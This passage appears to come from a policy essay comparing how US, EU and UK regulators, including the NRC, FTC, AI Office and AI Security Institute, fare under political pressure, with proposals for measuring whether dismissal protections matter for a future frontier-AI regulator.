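The public can now see less of how the NRC writes its rules. Commissioners used to vote publicly before the agency proposed a rule. Nieh confirmed in May that they no longer did so for rules going through White House review, which Trump had extended to independent agencies in February 2025. Nieh said the White House had left the technical content largely intact. A three-member steering committee, including someone on loan from outside the agency, was also overseeing the rewrite of the regulations, and no commissioner attended its meetings. Nieh denied that the committee was a "shadow commission".

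The rewriting has had mixed results. In October the agency finished a rule that lets applicants reuse data from reactors approved by the Energy or Defense departments. Critics feared this would weaken independent review, and the agency added a clause confirming that safety standards had not changed (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). In November it set strict deadlines for hearings on disputed licences but dropped a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers (National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026)).

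Another November rule would narrow the work of the NRC's committee of outside safety experts. The committee would no longer review licence renewals unless the commission asked, and would lose its right to a reply within 90 days when it recommended a new rule. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee's chair supported the change. It also reports that the NRC had extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee to June 2027, so the agency can still take longer when it thinks it needs to.

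#### What the NRC's experience can show

The executive order, Hanson's dismissal, White House review and the loss of staff all came within months of one another. Trump could have issued the same deadlines and appointed the same chair without dismissing anyone. The NRC's record therefore shows the combined effect of several kinds of presidential pressure, and the effect of dismissals cannot be isolated from it.

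Accident records also will not show soon whether protection from dismissal affects safety. Suppose each of the country's 95 or so nuclear reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. The chance of a decade with no serious accident is then about 91%. If weaker regulation doubled the risk, that chance would still be about 83%, so a decade without one would be very little evidence that regulation had not weakened.

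A refusal would be more informative than an approval. In January 2022 the NRC rejected an application from Oklo, a reactor start-up, for lack of information about possible accidents. One of Oklo's directors, Chris Wright, later became Trump's energy secretary. If the commission turned down a similarly weak application from a company with ties to the cabinet, that would be good evidence that its members could still say no. An approval might only mean that the company had improved its application.

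### The FTC without its Democrats

Trump's dismissal of the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025 probably changed fewer votes than it seems. The dismissal left two Republicans on the commission, and the Senate confirmed a third in April. The Republicans would have had a three-to-two majority even if the Democrats had stayed, as a new President's party usually does eventually.

For example, in December 2024 the FTC issued an order restricting Rytr, an AI company, over a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. Both Republicans voted against the order, including Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump soon made chair. A year later, after Trump had told the agency in his AI Action Plan to reconsider orders that burdened AI, the FTC cancelled it. The commission would probably have done so even if two Democrats had been there to object, but they would have published their reasons.

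The FTC's claim that it can override some state AI laws is similar. Branch contrasts it with earlier FTC rules, such as one on the sale of business opportunities, which left stricter state laws in place. He argues that commissioners who can be dismissed have more reason to adopt the President's priorities, but accepts that the change may not last. The claim followed *Slaughter*, but Trump had already ordered the agency in December 2025 to prepare a statement on the subject. The idea therefore did not come from the ruling, though the ruling may have made the commissioners less likely to resist.

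The FTC took Meta to trial in April 2025, even though Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly lobbied Trump for a settlement, and lost in November. But in August 2025 a judge blocked the FTC's investigation of Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticised Elon Musk's social network, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's speech. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had called for action against advertising boycotts before he became chair, so his own views may explain the investigation just as well as any fear of dismissal.

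With both Democrats gone, nobody inside the commission had an obvious reason to publish a dissent. A dissent could matter to an AI developer suing over a refused licence, because a commissioner's account of the evidence might be the best sign that the official reasons were false.

### The European Union

The EU regulates frontier models through the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is not legally independent of the politicians above it. Developers do not need a licence under the AI Act, but the Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge these decisions in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

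The law covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI rules by the think tank CSIS. The Commission has had the power to enforce the law's rules only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the Commission treats developers fairly.

No single national government can dismiss a European commissioner, even one it nominated, and commissioners must not take instructions from governments. The Commission's president can make a commissioner resign, and the European Parliament can remove all the commissioners together. Most of the AI Office's permanent officials have civil service protection. They are therefore safer from a national government than an American agency head is from the President, but their decisions still go through a political body.

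In September 2025 the European Commission reportedly postponed a competition fine against Google after its trade commissioner worried about American tariffs. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, could face the same worry whenever it acts against an American developer.

The EU is much stricter about national data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law. In 2008, Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri as data protection commissioner for a six-year term. The government then replaced his office with a new authority, and his job ended in January 2012, more than two years early. In *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that ending his term early broke EU law. It reasoned that an official who could lose the job early might obey the government without being ordered to, which it called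 "prior compliance".

The court treated this effect as a risk that the law must prevent and did not try to measure it. Its ruling came too late to save Jóri's job. Hungary apologised and paid him compensation but did not reinstate him. The case is good evidence that a court outside a country's government can enforce protection from dismissal, but weaker evidence that the protection changes regulators' decisions.

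### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, usually by agreement with their developers, and has no power to license or halt them. It is part of a government department, and ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in 2025. Its officials have ordinary civil service protection rather than fixed terms guaranteed by a special law.

The institute has still published regularly. In December 2025 it reported on trends across more than 30 models it had tested. By the following summer, its American counterpart, CAISI, no longer had public reports on particular models. Both work under politicians, so formal independence does not explain the difference, but Britain's larger budget and stronger tradition of a neutral civil service might. The institute also has an easier job than a regulator would, because its reports cannot keep a product off the market.

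Britain's competition regulator shows what may happen when a body does have that kind of power. In January 2025 ministers who wanted faster economic growth pushed out its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and temporarily replaced him with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon in Britain. The law allows ministers to remove the chair only on limited grounds, but they did not need to use those grounds because Bokkerink resigned. The regulator soon promised quicker merger reviews. It had begun to move in that direction a few months earlier, so the change of chair explains at most part of the shift.

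### Evidence that would settle the question

A good test would compare similar decisions by officials with and without protection, under the same President. *Cook* and *Slaughter* have made this comparison possible in banking. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency approve bank mergers under the same statute, but the President needs cause to dismiss a Fed governor and can dismiss the comptroller without it. Researchers could check whether politically connected banks do better at one agency than the other, and whether the gap has grown since 2025. They would have to allow for differences between the two agencies' banks, because a bank can partly choose its regulator by choosing its type of charter.

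Researchers would also need many decisions. Suppose protected officials overrule their staff in 5% of cases and unprotected officials in 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 435 decisions of each kind. A handful of frontier developers might apply for 20 licences a year between them, so collecting enough decisions from the AI regulator alone could take decades.

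The NRC makes hundreds of routine licensing decisions a year, but no President cares about most of them. The useful cases for studying protection from dismissal are the few in which the President is known to want one outcome and the evidence supports another. For those, a researcher would want the staff's recommendation, the final decision, and a record of who contacted the regulator in between, but American agencies seldom publish all three.

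Congress could require an AI regulator to keep such a record from the start. Staff would file their recommendation on each model before the head of the agency saw the case, and an inspector general would hold a copy. The agency would publish the recommendation after the decision, with any secrets removed. If the head overruled the staff only four times in three years, but always in favour of a company that the President had praised, that would still be strong evidence of favouritism.

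State regulators could help show what protection from dismissal adds, because *Slaughter* does not apply to them. If California protected the head of an AI regulator and New York did not, researchers could send both agencies' files on the same model to outside experts and ask which decision the evidence supported. Two states would be too few to prove much, and California might differ from New York in other ways, as Germany did from Spain. But both regulators would judge the same product at the same time, which was not possible in the studies of central banks.
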